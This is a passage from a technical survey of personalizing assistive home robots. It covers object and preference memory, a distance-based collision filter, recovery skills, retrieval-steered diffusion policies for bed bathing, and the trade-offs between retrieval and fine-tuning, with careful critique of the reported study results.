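The record of objects is a text file that a caregiver could read, with one section per place. Each section lists the objects there and gives a short description. The planner names the places itself, and a new observation replaces the whole section for that place. If the user says where something is, the planner records it without sending the robot to check. However, the prompt instructs the planner to use an entry only to decide where to look, so the robot should see the object before reaching for it.

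Wang and colleagues tested the record in a simulation with four places: a garage, a dining table, a kitchen and a study desk. The planner had to choose where to send the robot for an object, but no arm moved. The user named the object in half the tests and relied on a photograph in the other half. With memory, the user could send the photograph once, say "this is mine", and later ask for "mine". That could help someone who finds it hard to describe things aloud.

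| How the user identified the object | Correct place without memory | Correct place with memory | Median time without memory | Median time with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 77 of 88 | 88 of 88 | 28.6 s | 7.0 s |
| By photograph | 77 of 88 | 88 of 88 | 34.6 s | 7.1 s |

Without memory, the planner had to request pictures of the places before it could choose. A real robot would also have to drive between the places, so memory would probably save more time in a home.

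The researchers then moved the objects without updating their recorded locations. The planner both added the new location and removed the old one in 76 of 88 cases when the user named the object and in 77 of 88 when the user relied on a photograph. The code can force the planner to write an update but cannot ensure that it is correct. Follow-up requests went to the right place more often, in 83 and 85 of 88 cases, respectively. When the researchers swapped ingredients under colored lids in front of a real robot arm, 9 of the 12 subtasks were correct.

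Forcing these corrections is worthwhile because outdated locations, like outdated preferences, can be worse than no memory. In *Lifelong small-object navigation in changing object layouts* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot looked for small objects that people sometimes moved between searches. It found 36.7% of them when it corrected its memory, 33.1% when it had no memory of earlier searches, and only 24.9% when it kept using entries it had already found to be wrong.

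### When an old routine comes back

Replacing an entry also discards information that may become useful again. Someone with multiple sclerosis might keep a water glass in the kitchen most weeks and beside the bed during a relapse. CarryOn records only where the glass is now, so it has to learn the bedside location again at each relapse.

In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested this situation in simulated homes with eight or nine rooms and about 76 to 104 objects. One resident falls ill for ten days, recovers, and later falls ill again. The robot is never told about the illness and only sees that things have moved. When someone asks for an object, it may look in up to three rooms.

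The simplest memory used no language model. It listed every room where the robot had seen each object, starting with the most recent. Two other memories consisted only of notes that a language model revised each night. A fourth method gave the language model the list of past sightings without any notes.

| Memory | First room correct | Fall on day 1 of first illness | Fall on day 1 of second illness |
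|---|---|---|---|
| List of rooms, no language model | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Notes with conditions attached | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes that the model merges and rewrites | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |
| Past sightings, read by a language model | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |

The first column covers all questions in ten homes. The other two cover only objects that changed rooms, in three homes, with 4 to 11 questions per home on the first day of the second illness. Those two columns are good evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. The difference between 82.1% and 85.2% could also be due to chance.

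The notes failed because they recorded where things went but not why. A week after the first recovery, 426 of the language models' notes still placed an object where it had been during the illness, and none of them mentioned sickness. When the researchers told the model in a separate test that the resident was ill, it predicted the right rooms for 47 of 59 questions, but in seven of eight runs it later dropped the illness from its notes.

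CarryOn could avoid most of this loss by dating its old entries instead of deleting them. This would take little storage, since the raw sightings in the study took up less than 75 kilobytes a day. But more history does not help by itself. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) tested whether a simulated robot could work out which of a user's belongings a request meant after the user's habits had changed. GPT-5 succeeded in 7.7% of cases with the raw record of earlier interactions and in 13.5% with a memory organized by object. Wang and Srivastava's robot had an easier task, because the software gave it only the sightings of the object in question.

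### Lasting preferences and passing requests

CarryOn stores each user's preferences in another text file. The planner can write to it during a conversation, and after each task a second language model, the summarizer, looks for anything the planner missed. Both are told to store only what will still be true in future conversations, so they should store "Always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "I don't want meat today." In one example, a user says that he takes his charger everywhere, even to the gym, and that he has to leave by five, and CarryOn stores only the habit of taking the charger.

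This rule addresses a problem found in tests of chat assistants, which read too much into passing remarks. But some needs are temporary and still outlast a single conversation. A person who has to avoid dairy during a ten-day course of antibiotics will still have to avoid it in the next conversation, but not next month. An entry with an expiry date would fit this case, but CarryOn's files have no field for one.

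Wang and colleagues tested the profiles by having a real arm make sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. They counted how many of the planner's subtasks, such as adding the lettuce, were correct. All 24 were correct when the request described the sandwich, and also when the user had stated the preference earlier, among unrelated remarks, and the program had since restarted. After the user changed the preference, 20 of 24 were correct. A sandwich takes three or four subtasks, so the four errors could have affected one to four sandwiches.

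### Two users and one robot

Each user has a separate file, but the software puts all the files into the planner's prompt, with an instruction to apply only the facts from the requester's file. The researchers tested this with two users who lived in different places and had different packing habits. The robot looked up the local weather, then chose among a cap, a cup, an umbrella, a charger and a towel for outings such as a run or a commute. With both profiles stored, 16 of 18 subtasks were correct, compared with 16 of 16 in a condition that did not test a second profile.

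Even if the second profile had made no difference, both errors would have fallen among those 18 subtasks about 27% of the time, so they don't prove that it confused the planner. But other research suggests the risk is real. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) reports that language models sometimes acted on another person's preferences even when labels showed whose they were and the prompt gave priority to the current user's. In one case, the current user wanted a drink with extra ice, and the other user had ordered the same drink hot.

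A safer design would load only the current user's file. *AFA* (2026) describes a conversational assistant for shared homes that uses a separate database for each user so that one person's information is not available in another's conversation. CarryOn has a reason to show the planner more than one file, though, since a user may ask for someone else's cup. The software could share who owns what and keep diets and health private.

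Even separate files for each user only work if the robot knows who is speaking. Under CarryOn's prompt, a person who gives their name remains the current user until someone else gives theirs. A partner who walks in and asks for lunch without giving a name would get a meal chosen for the previous speaker's diet. Recognizing people by sight can also fail. In a home study described in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), a robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder.

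The two users in CarryOn's test differed in habits but not in physical ability, and no disabled people took part in any of its tests. So the results don't show whether someone with slurred speech could correct a profile, or whether a person who relies on the robot would notice a wrong entry in time.

### Medicine and allergies

An error rate that is tolerable for sandwiches can be dangerous for medicine. If the robot's record of the pills' location is out of date, it will usually just lose time, because it has to look before it reaches. Mistaking a similar object for the pills is more dangerous. The Visual Judge describes shape, color and material, and two white bottles may match on all three. Wang and colleagues list misidentified objects among the failures in their test with the colored lids. For medicine, a barcode or a person should confirm what the robot has found.

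A mistake in a profile is worse, because the robot may have nothing to check it against. If the planner applied the wrong person's diet, the robot could correctly identify peanut sauce and still serve it to someone who is allergic. With two stored profiles, one subtask in nine was wrong, which would be far too high an error rate in this situation.

CarryOn stores things a user must avoid as a special type of entry, which its prompt labels "hard prohibitions". But the same prompt lets a new request override anything on file for the current task. A visitor who asks for peanut sauce without giving a name could therefore override the allergy entry of the person whose profile is active. The planner might refuse anyway, but no code requires it to. As in Coloring Between the Lines, a limit that protects someone from injury belongs among the fixed constraints. A software check could compare each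 instruction with a list of the user's allergens before the instruction reaches the arm, though it would miss ingredients that the instruction doesn't name, such as nuts in a sauce.

The system also has to record the allergy in the file. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, wrote 100 conversations in which a user mentions facts in passing, such as a drug allergy, and needs them at the end. A language model with the full conversation in memory recalled them 97% of the time. When the software first compressed the memory to a fifth of its size, as a small device might have to, recall fell to 0–1%. In 99% of the failures, the model asked for the information again instead of inventing an answer, which is safer but requires a user who can reply.

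Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping such facts in a separate store that people can inspect, and CarryOn's profiles are one. Someone still has to check that the summarizer recorded the allergy, but a caregiver could do this in a minute by reading the profile before the first meal.

### A filter based on distance

The safety filter works on the VLA's movements and doesn't use the profiles. The VLA proposes several small actions at a time, and the filter examines the next five, which cover a quarter of a second. The arm lags behind its commands, so the filter predicts its motion with a spring and damper like those in a movement primitive:

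p̈ = ω²(p_goal − p) − 2ωṗ

Here p is the gripper's position, p_goal is the action's target position, and ω, about 12 per second, sets how quickly the arm responds. The filter also predicts how the gripper will turn and where any held object will be.

The filter then measures the distance from the gripper and the held object to the nearest obstacle at each step. It releases only the actions before the first step where either distance is 6.67 cm or less. Suppose the predicted distances are 9.0, 8.2, 7.3, 6.5 and 5.8 cm. The arm may carry out the first three actions, and the VLA then has to propose new ones. If even the first action comes too close, the arm backs up and away from the obstacle and looks again. The 6.67 cm threshold is a 1.51 cm margin plus the largest distance the gripper can travel in five steps.

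The arm has to touch some things to do its job. A model reads the instruction and names the target and the destination. The software then finds them in the camera image and removes them from the list of obstacles where contact is necessary. It treats everything else in view as an obstacle, even things it cannot identify. But if the software mistook the fingers around a cup for part of the cup, the filter would let the gripper touch them.

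### Fewer collisions, but no more finished tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on LIBERO-Safety, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built to measure whether VLAs avoid forbidden contact and excessive gripper force. Half of the 900 episodes had obstacles on a table, and the other half had a human hand holding an object. Some obstacles moved, and others had shapes or postures missing from the fine-tuning data.

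For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted a filter from *VLSA* (2025). The filter identifies the most critical obstacle and uses a barrier function to correct actions that would bring the robot too close to it.

| VLA | Violations, no filter | Violations, VLSA | Violations, CarryOn | Success without violation, no filter | Success without violation, CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on safe demonstrations | 52.6% | 37.7% | 6.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |
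| π0.5, original | 71.1% | 49.8% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 14.8% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 4.3% | 13.9% |

For the fine-tuned model, the filter prevented violations but did not make the robot better at its tasks. The share of episodes that ended with neither a violation nor a success rose from 22% without the filter to 68% with it, so nearly all the prevented violations became unfinished tasks. An unfinished task is much better than a collision, but a user who lives alone would still not get the help they need.

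The other three models completed more tasks cleanly with the filter, though none reached 15%. They also violated constraints three to four times as often as the fine-tuned model with the same filter. The 6.1% therefore applies to one combination of VLA and filter, so a developer who replaced the VLA would have to repeat the tests.

The starting figure of 52.6% is also in doubt. In the easiest tabletop tests, Wang and colleagues recorded violations in 69.3% of the fine-tuned model's episodes, while Cui and colleagues, who trained the model, report collisions in 2.7%. For unfamiliar hand postures, the figures are 80.7% and 10.0%. The two teams may have counted different events, but that would not explain why Cui and colleagues also report much higher success rates. The comparison with and without the filter is more reliable because the same team ran both tests.

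The researchers tested the filter on a real arm, using a VLA that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When they put an obstacle in its path, the filter raised the number of trials without contact from 0 to 20 out of 20.

The software takes an average of 171 milliseconds to process camera input. A hand moving at half a meter per second travels about 8.5 cm in that time, which is farther than the filter's threshold. The simulated tests included moving hands, but a spasm may be faster than those movements.

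The distance rule also works poorly for feeding and washing, where the robot has to reach the user's body. If the face counts as an obstacle, the spoon has to stop 6.67 cm away. If the software exempts the face, the filter no longer limits how the spoon approaches it, and force limits like those on the Washington arm would have to take over. Distance also doesn't cover everything that matters farther away, such as whether a knife points at someone. Fixed constraints alone missed many such requirements in caregiving simulations by Wu and colleagues at Cornell.

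### Recovery settings that change within limits

When the Visual Judge reports a failure, such as a dropped object, CarryOn suspends the VLA and runs a recovery skill. The arm moves back to get a clear view, finds the object, grasps it and lifts it. The software measures how far the gripper has closed to check that it is holding something. If so, the arm carries the object near its destination, the software checks the grip again, and the VLA resumes.

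CarryOn can revise this skill without retraining. Between rounds of tests, language models review up to three failed attempts for each object. They may propose changing the grasp height or turning on a check that the robot has found the right object. Ordinary code rejects any proposal that has the wrong form or a number outside the permitted range. CarryOn saves each accepted revision as a new version of the skill.

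For a bottle of barbecue sauce, two proposed gripper heights passed the range check, and only running the robot showed which was better. In the failures that the models reviewed, the gripper had aimed for a height of 66 mm and jammed at about 110 mm, so the model proposed 110 mm. The gripper stopped jamming, but the bottle often slipped out during the lift, and the robot succeeded in only 3 of 17 repeated trials. The model then proposed 105 mm, and 11 of the remaining 14 trials succeeded.

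Wang and colleagues report that recovery raised success from 13% to 80%. They used 200 simulated episodes in which an object jumped 12 cm away after the robot had lifted it. After each revision, they reran only the episodes that had failed:

| Version | Episodes attempted | Successes | Total successes out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 200 | 26 | 26 (13%) |
| Original recovery skill | 200 | 58 | 58 (29%) |
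| After first revision | 142 | 83 | 141 (70.5%) |
| After second revision | 59 | 19 | 160 (80%) |

So 80% is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded in at least one of three rounds, not the success rate of the final skill, which the researchers never ran on all 200 episodes. Repetition alone could have raised the total. If every attempt with the original skill had the same 29% chance of success, three rounds would give 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. The actual result of repeating it would be lower, because the episodes that fail once are usually the harder ones. The first revision clearly helped, since it solved 58% of the episodes that the original skill had failed, but the evidence for the second is weaker.

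The real-arm test has the same ambiguity. After an operator took an object away and put it elsewhere, the VLA alone completed 3 of 20 trials, and the original recovery skill completed 9. A revised version, which reached 2 cm lower, completed 18 (90%). But the revised version could try three times per trial and the original only once, and three tries at the original's 45% success rate would already give about 83%.

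Repeated attempts are acceptable when a carrot has fallen into a pan, but if a spoon has slipped near someone's mouth, each attempt brings the gripper back toward the face. In that case, the developers would have to limit the number of attempts, where they may happen and the grasp height.

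## RAG-Diff: steering an unchanged policy with stored demonstrations

RAG-Diff steers a frozen diffusion policy with stored demonstrations and the limits attached to them. Ye and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, made bed bathing one of its main tests. CarryOn's filter keeps the arm away from people, but a bathing robot has to press a cloth against the person's skin, and how hard and where it may press depends on the person.

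### From noise to a washing stroke

This policy starts from noise in the form of a short sequence of random hand positions. At each step, the network estimates how much of the sequence is noise and removes some of it. The robot carries out the finished movement, looks again and generates the next one. Since the starting noise is random, the same scene can lead to different strokes.

The developers train the network once, on general demonstrations. They also cut these demonstrations into short, overlapping snippets and store them in a memory. Each snippet contains camera images, the positions of the robot and the person, the hand's movement, and a user's limits, such as a maximum force.

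During washing, the software does the following:

1. A pretrained vision-language network turns the latest camera images into a list of numbers.
2. The software compares this list with the one stored for each snippet and scores how similar they are.
3. The best match supplies an example movement and the limits to apply.
4. The example and the limits both influence the refinement of the noise into a movement.

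Ye and colleagues write the fourth step in terms of the noise that the network removes. In terms of the movement it predicts, the same update is

A_new = A_base + w₁(A_example − A_base) − w₂∇J(A_base)

A_base is the finished movement the network predicts from the current scene alone, and A_example is its prediction when it also receives the snippet. The second term pulls the movement toward the example, with strength w₁. J is a penalty for breaking the user's limits, and ∇J is the direction in which J increases fastest, so the third term pushes the movement away from violations, with strength w₂. This term resembles the training step θ − α∇L, but it changes one movement without changing the network's weights.

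The pull works best early, when the sequence is mostly noise and the network could still produce any of several kinds of stroke, and the push works best late, when there is a definite movement to correct.

### A force limit and an area to avoid

To find a person's force limit, the robot held the bathing tool over the upper arm and forearm, pressed gently, and gradually pressed harder. When the person reported discomfort, the robot stopped, and the software stored the force at that moment as the limit. The user can also name an area to avoid, such as a rash. For these two wishes the penalty is

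J = λ_F Σ max(0, f_t − F)² + λ_A Σ max(0, m − d_t)²

where f_t is the predicted force at moment t, F is the user's limit, d_t is the hand's distance from the area to avoid, and m is a safety margin around it. λ_F and λ_A set how much each wish counts. If the limit is 6 newtons and the predicted forces are 5, 6, 7 and 8, the force penalties are 0, 0, 1 and 4.

People can easily understand this limit because they have felt that force. But discomfort begins at that force, and the formula includes no margin for it like the one around the rash. Storing a slightly lower value would add one. Someone with reduced feeling in the arm might also report discomfort too late, so a therapist would have to set their limit another way.

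The robot also has to predict the force before it moves, which a small network does from the planned hand positions and the current state of the robot and person. If its prediction is 2 newtons too low, a stroke that presses with 8 newtons counts as 6 and receives no penalty. A spasm during the stroke could also raise the force even if the plan stays the same.

### Overwriting an entry or adding one

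Users can ask for a gentler touch while the robot is washing them. The software then finds the stored snippet most similar to the current view. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the software replaces that snippet's limit with the new one. Otherwise, it adds a new entry with the latest images, movement and limit.

Ye and colleagues chose their threshold by looking for a gap between the scores of matching and non-matching scenes. Another home, with different bedding or lighting, may not have a gap in the same place. If the threshold is too low, a request about the forearm could overwrite the limit for the upper arm. If it is too high, the memory could fill with near-duplicates that have conflicting limits.

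The memory is organized by what the camera sees, but many preferences depend on things that aren't visible. If someone's spasticity is worse in the evening, their arm may still look the same as in the morning. An evening request for a lighter touch would then overwrite the morning limit, and the user would have to correct the robot again the next day. Two people in one household may also have arms that look alike, a problem CarryOn avoids by storing preferences under the user's name.

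### What the tests found

Ye and colleagues first tested bed bathing in simulation, where success meant removing more than 75% of the paint from an arm. Lower violation scores are better:

| How the robot chose its movement | Success | Force violations | Avoided-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 62% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Best of several movements from the base policy | 50% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
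| Base policy steered by a separately trained classifier | 54% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Example only | 70% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Limits only | 66% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Example and limits (RAG-Diff) | 74% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The example mainly helped the robot finish the job, and the limits reduced the violations. With the limits alone, the force score was 0.18. Adding the example lowered it to 0.17, a negligible difference given how much the scores varied. A developer who wanted a bathing robot that is easier to check could therefore leave out the examples, but success would drop by about eight points.

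The examples mattered more in other simulated tasks. When the robot had to hand over medicine where the user could reach it, success was 61% for the base policy, 62% with limits only and 81% with limits and examples. For cleaning the shelf the user preferred, the rates were 43%, 72% and 84%.

On a real arm with a manikin, RAG-Diff succeeded in 7 of 10 bathing trials and the base policy in 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across all four real tasks, RAG-Diff succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and the base policy in 21, which is better evidence that the steering helps. The bathing violation scores reported for the manikin are identical to the simulated ones for all six methods, including the spreads, so they provide no separate evidence about real contact.

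Eleven people then let the robot wash paint off one arm. Nine were young adults without mobility limitations (average age 22) who wore bands that restricted their movement. The other two were 63 and 64. Each person tried RAG-Diff and the classifier-steered policy in random order and could ask for changes. On a five-point scale, they rated RAG-Diff 4.42 for comfort of contact and 4.29 for adapting to their preferences, compared with 3.09 and 1.82 for the classifier-steered policy. They preferred RAG-Diff in 82% of trials, and in every trial where they had changed a preference.

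The alternative could not adapt, however. Its force limit stayed at 10 newtons, a value from a pilot with three people, and it avoided the area around the armpit whatever the participant said. So the study is good evidence that people want a washing robot to respond to them, but it can't separate the benefit of the stored demonstrations from the benefit of an adjustable force limit. Comparison with a robot that had a simple force slider would have been a harder test. All the measures were ratings, so they don't show how often the robot exceeded someone's limit. The bands also don't reproduce fragile skin, spasticity or loss of feeling.

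### When the memory returns the wrong example

Ye and colleagues report that retrieval sometimes went wrong in scenes that looked alike but differed in meaning. The robot may then apply the wrong limits, or receive an example so unlike its situation that it moves erratically. Suppose a user has a rash on the left forearm but not the right. If the robot is washing the left arm but retrieves a snippet of the right, the snippet contains no record of an area to avoid, so the third term of the update does nothing to protect the rash.

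The best evidence on how often retrieval fails comes from *When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026). The study tested a VLA that had been trained to use retrieved examples, on 25 simulated tasks left out of that training. When the researchers searched the memory with images from expert demonstrations, 87.2% of the retrieved examples came from the right task, compared with 51.8% when they used images from the robot's own attempts. An imperfect robot gets into positions that no expert demonstrated, and those are harder to match. A developer who tests retrieval only on expert demonstrations will therefore overestimate how well it works in use.

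The robot systematically confused some pairs of tasks. It retrieved examples of putting a bowl on top of a cabinet when it had to put the bowl in the bottom drawer, and vice versa. But a wrong match did not always cause failure. When told to turn on a stove, the robot kept retrieving examples of turning on the stove and putting a pan on it, and it still succeeded every time. Even with randomly chosen examples, it completed 26% of its tasks, compared with 40% when it matched examples by image.

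RAG-Diff takes both the movement and the force limits from the same match. A related movement can still be useful, but the force limits must come from the right person and body part. A safer design would retrieve only the movement and keep the limits for each user and body part in a short list that a caregiver could read. The robot would still have to recognize which part it was washing, but testers could measure that separately.

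Better matching might also help. Ye and colleagues suggest including the robot's joint positions in the search. Liu and colleagues tried something similar, and it scored best on recorded data but completed 36.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than matching by image, though the difference could be chance. In *RA-VLA*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose image networks often returned the wrong phase of a motion, such as carrying an object when the robot was about to pick it up. They trained a small search network to match moments when demonstrators had moved in similar ways, which raised success from 10.2% to 53.2% on one set of ten simulated tasks.

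Jang and colleagues also warn that someone could put harmful demonstrations into the memory. In a home, a clumsy recording made in good faith is probably more likely. Software can check a snippet's speed, path and stored limits before accepting it. Checking what the network will do with the snippet is harder, because the result also depends on the present scene, the starting noise and the strengths w₁ and w₂. RAG-Diff's base network never received snippets as extra input during training, so its training gives no assurance that it will respond sensibly to an unfamiliar one.

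### Soft guidance and hard limits

RAG-Diff can exceed the user's limit even with the right match and a perfect force prediction. Ye and colleagues describe these limits as soft guidance and recommend adding hard safeguards before real use.

As a simplified example, suppose the policy usually presses with 10 newtons and the user's limit is 6. The policy pulls the force f back toward 10 with strength (10 − f)/4, and the penalty pushes it down with strength w(f − 6). The two balance at 6.8 newtons if w is 1 and at 6.1 if w is 10. Raising w brings the force closer to the limit but never all the way down to it, because the penalty's push falls to zero there. Pushing too hard can also force the robot into movements the network never learned, which may no longer clean the arm.

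*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) describes another weakness. Early in the refinement, the network's estimate of the finished movement may be an average of passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, which can go straight through the obstacle. A penalty calculated from that estimate may not push the movement toward either side. RAG-Diff calculates its penalties from the same kind of estimate, so a rash in the middle of the forearm could cause this problem.

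Their alternative, CS-Pi, waits until the network has finished a movement. If the movement breaks a constraint, the software finds the nearest one that doesn't, adds some noise to it and lets the unchanged network refine it again. The network restarts from

n = k/(k + r)

where n = 0 means pure noise and n = 1 a finished movement, r is the distance by which the software had to shift the movement, and k is a constant. A large correction adds a lot of noise, so the network can switch to the other side of the obstacle. The loop ends when the network proposes a movement that meets the constraint. If that takes too long, the software can execute the nearest permitted movement instead, even if it may not complete the task.

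In a simulated shelf task, CS-Pi finished without a collision in 81% of trials, compared with 55% for executing the nearest permitted movement and 32% for guidance by penalties. CS-Pi requires a constraint that software can check exactly. An area to avoid would qualify if the robot knows the area's location, but checking a force limit would still depend on a prediction.

A separate filter can enforce limits after the policy has chosen a movement. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) calculates everywhere the robot and a nearby person could be before the arm can stop. If they might collide in a harmful way, the arm brakes but stays on its planned path, because a diffusion policy performs poorly in positions absent from its training data. In three simulated tasks with a moving object nearby, the robot succeeded in 72% of trials with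 this filter, 4% with a barrier function that changed its path, and 91% with a standard controller and no protection.

The filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if the sensors' errors and the person's speed stay within assumed bounds, which a spasm could exceed. Römer and colleagues also tried the filter on a real feeding task, where the robot has to touch the person. For such tasks, the filter permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below the threshold for pain or injury. This limits impacts but not steady pressure, because an arm that presses without moving has no kinetic energy.

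For washing, the robot would therefore also need a cutoff based on measured force, like the Washington arm's. The developer could set the cutoff from the user's calibration, and it would apply no matter which snippet the robot retrieved. The force might still briefly exceed the cutoff while the arm retreats, which is another reason to set it below the point of discomfort.

### Retrieving demonstrations or training on them

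A caregiver could also use a few recorded washing strokes to train a network. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of retrieval and training, with 3,450 trials on a real arm at Imperial College London. Its retrieval method, MT3, is simpler than RAG-Diff. Before moving, the robot finds one demonstration of the same kind of task on an object with a similar shape and position. It then moves its hand to the corresponding starting point and replays the recorded motion.

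With three demonstrations per task, MT3 did better than every trained method, even when those methods had 50 demonstrations per task. Part of its advantage came from splitting each task into reaching the object and handling it, which also helped trained networks. But retrieval also beat training within each stage.

A single network that learned whole motions gained more from additional data than MT3 did. It improved fastest between 10 and 50 demonstrations per task, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually, though it didn't in their tests. Spreading 150 demonstrations over more tasks also helped the network, because it could learn what the tasks had in common. MT3 got worse at the tasks it had been taught when the demonstrations were spread this way, since it sometimes chose one with a different object in a more similar position. MT3 also can't blend two demonstrations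 when the right movement lies between them.

The researchers then taught MT3 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each, which took 17 hours. It succeeded in 78% of trials on these tasks and 68% of trials on 100 tasks with new objects. Retrieval errors caused 22% of the failures on the taught tasks.

MT3 is also easier to predict than RAG-Diff. A person can see which demonstration it has selected and where the motion will start, and can stop the robot before it moves. MT3 then replays the motion as demonstrated, much as a movement primitive keeps its taught shape. However, it uses no new visual input once the replay begins, and it had trouble with soft objects such as fabric and backpacks. A person's arm that yields under the cloth or jerks away would be at least as difficult.

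Methods that feed examples into a network can react during the movement, but they may do things nobody demonstrated. In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave a VLA model 20 demonstrations of moving a plate by putting the gripper into its hollows. The robot instead closed its gripper and pushed the plate from the side. That worked for a plate, but a caregiver who had demonstrated a gentle washing stroke would not have approved a different stroke.

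Sridhar and colleagues compared retrieval and fine-tuning on the same 20 demonstrations for each new task:

| Use of the demonstrations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Retrieval only | 31.25% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.67% |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 61.67% |

The first two percentages are consistent with 80 trials and the last two with 60, so the methods may not have been tested on the same tasks. Retrieval also had an advantage because the developers had first trained the model on 400 other demonstrations to make it use examples. A manufacturer could do this training once, before validation, and ship the same weights to everyone. With only five examples, the retrieval version began to behave like the original model, and it could not handle large changes in the camera's position or the scene.

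Retrieval is the better choice for someone with one or two recordings, and software can add or delete an example immediately. With 20 recordings, retrieval and fine-tuning performed about equally well. Combining them worked about twice as well as either alone, but it requires new weights for each task.

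## The alternative: updating the network's weights for one user

With more recordings, fine-tuning could do more than retrieval because it changes the network itself and can in principle alter any movement the robot makes. This also makes its effects hard to check.

### The case for new weights

Retraining might teach a robot a technique that no developer has listed as a skill. Suppose someone's hand clenches whenever cloth touches it, and their caregiver has learned to wait, turn the wrist slightly and slide the sleeve on as the fingers relax. The caregiver may be unable to describe the timing, but sensors could record it, and a network trained on enough recordings might learn when to wait. Zhu (2025) similarly argues in *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* that choosing from a list of predefined motions limits how expressively robots can move, which matters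 most in tasks with a lot of contact.

A robot that serves one person also doesn't have to work everywhere. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard from 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a dish rack from 100. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 70–80% in the setting where they recorded the demonstrations, but only 30–50% with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. That would be a serious problem for a manufacturer with thousands of customers, though someone who wants help with their own plates and rack might not mind. But one home can vary a lot too, as Ko's did when meals alternated between bed and wheelchair.

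Fine-tuning can also make a VLA follow preferences that it otherwise ignores. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, added preferences to the instructions for simulated household tasks and graded how well the robot satisfied them. These are the scores of one VLA, π0.5:

| Type of preference | Example | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Keep away from the stove | 24.4% | 85.4% |
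| Skill | Pick up the mug by its handle | 25.0% | 76.7% |
| User profile | Use a coaster, because the user protects table surfaces | 19.1% | 85.2% |

A completed task could score 0, 25, 75 or 100%, and a failed one scored 0. Before fine-tuning, the robot completed nearly all the motion and skill tasks but averaged about 25%, which means that it largely didn't do them the way the user wanted.

The improvement did not carry over well to other rooms. When the same tasks and preferences appeared in a layout that was not in the training data, the overall score fell from 82.5% to 28.4%.

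The third row is also weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it looks. A planner like CarryOn's could read the profile and instruct the VLA to use the coaster. Handling personal belongings doesn't necessarily require new weights either. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes software that marks the user's object in the camera image. In simulation, marking the object raised an unchanged VLA's success rate at picking up "my pen holder" from 8.5% to 60.3%. The case for retraining is therefore strongest for preferences about how the robot moves.

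### Full fine-tuning and small adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network. Most of them are arranged in matrices, and a matrix W with d rows and k columns has d × k weights. The usual cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so training sets only r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 16, that is 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The rank limits how varied the change can be, because the added part can respond to at most r independent patterns in its input. A developer can store each user's A and B in a separate file, called an adapter.

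A small adapter can still change behavior a great deal. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) used an even more compact kind to make a simulated robot carry objects higher, which a user might want so that a full bowl clears the laptop on their table. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the path by about 2 mm. Training 256 values in a VLA with seven billion weights raised it by 120 mm in one task and 135 mm in another, and the robot still succeeded in 92% of trials. But its success on eight other tasks in the same scene fell from 96% to 24%. The number of trained values is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer has to retest.

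Tcheng and Zhu could recover much of this loss by multiplying the whole adapter by a number α between 0 and 1. At 0, the robot has its original weights. A different training method produced a 256-number adapter with a better balance:

| Strength of the adapter, α | Increase in carrying height | Success on the eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 32 mm | 93% |
| 1 | 65 mm | 54% |

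This suggests a way to combine the two strategies. A developer could train a "carry higher" adapter once, test it at several strengths, and let users adjust α as an ordinary setting within the tested range. *TacStyle* (2026) does something similar for how hard a robot wipes. It trains the policy to accept a style value as an extra input, and a language model later sets that value based on the user's words.

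Tcheng and Zhu trained the adapters only in simulation and each only once, so another run might give different numbers. Their better method needed 12,800 simulated attempts for an adapter of this size. A robot cannot practice thousands of times on someone's face, so personal training for feeding or washing would have to rely on simulation or demonstrations.

### Merging old and new weights

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during training catastrophic forgetting. To reduce it, Yadav and colleagues average the weights from before and after fine-tuning, a method they call RETAIN:

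θ_merged = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

With α at 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. In new settings, the merged network scored over 60% on the plates and close to 80% on the whiteboard, compared with 30–50% for ordinary fine-tuning. A network at this midpoint might not have worked at all, because the weights follow a far from straight path during training.

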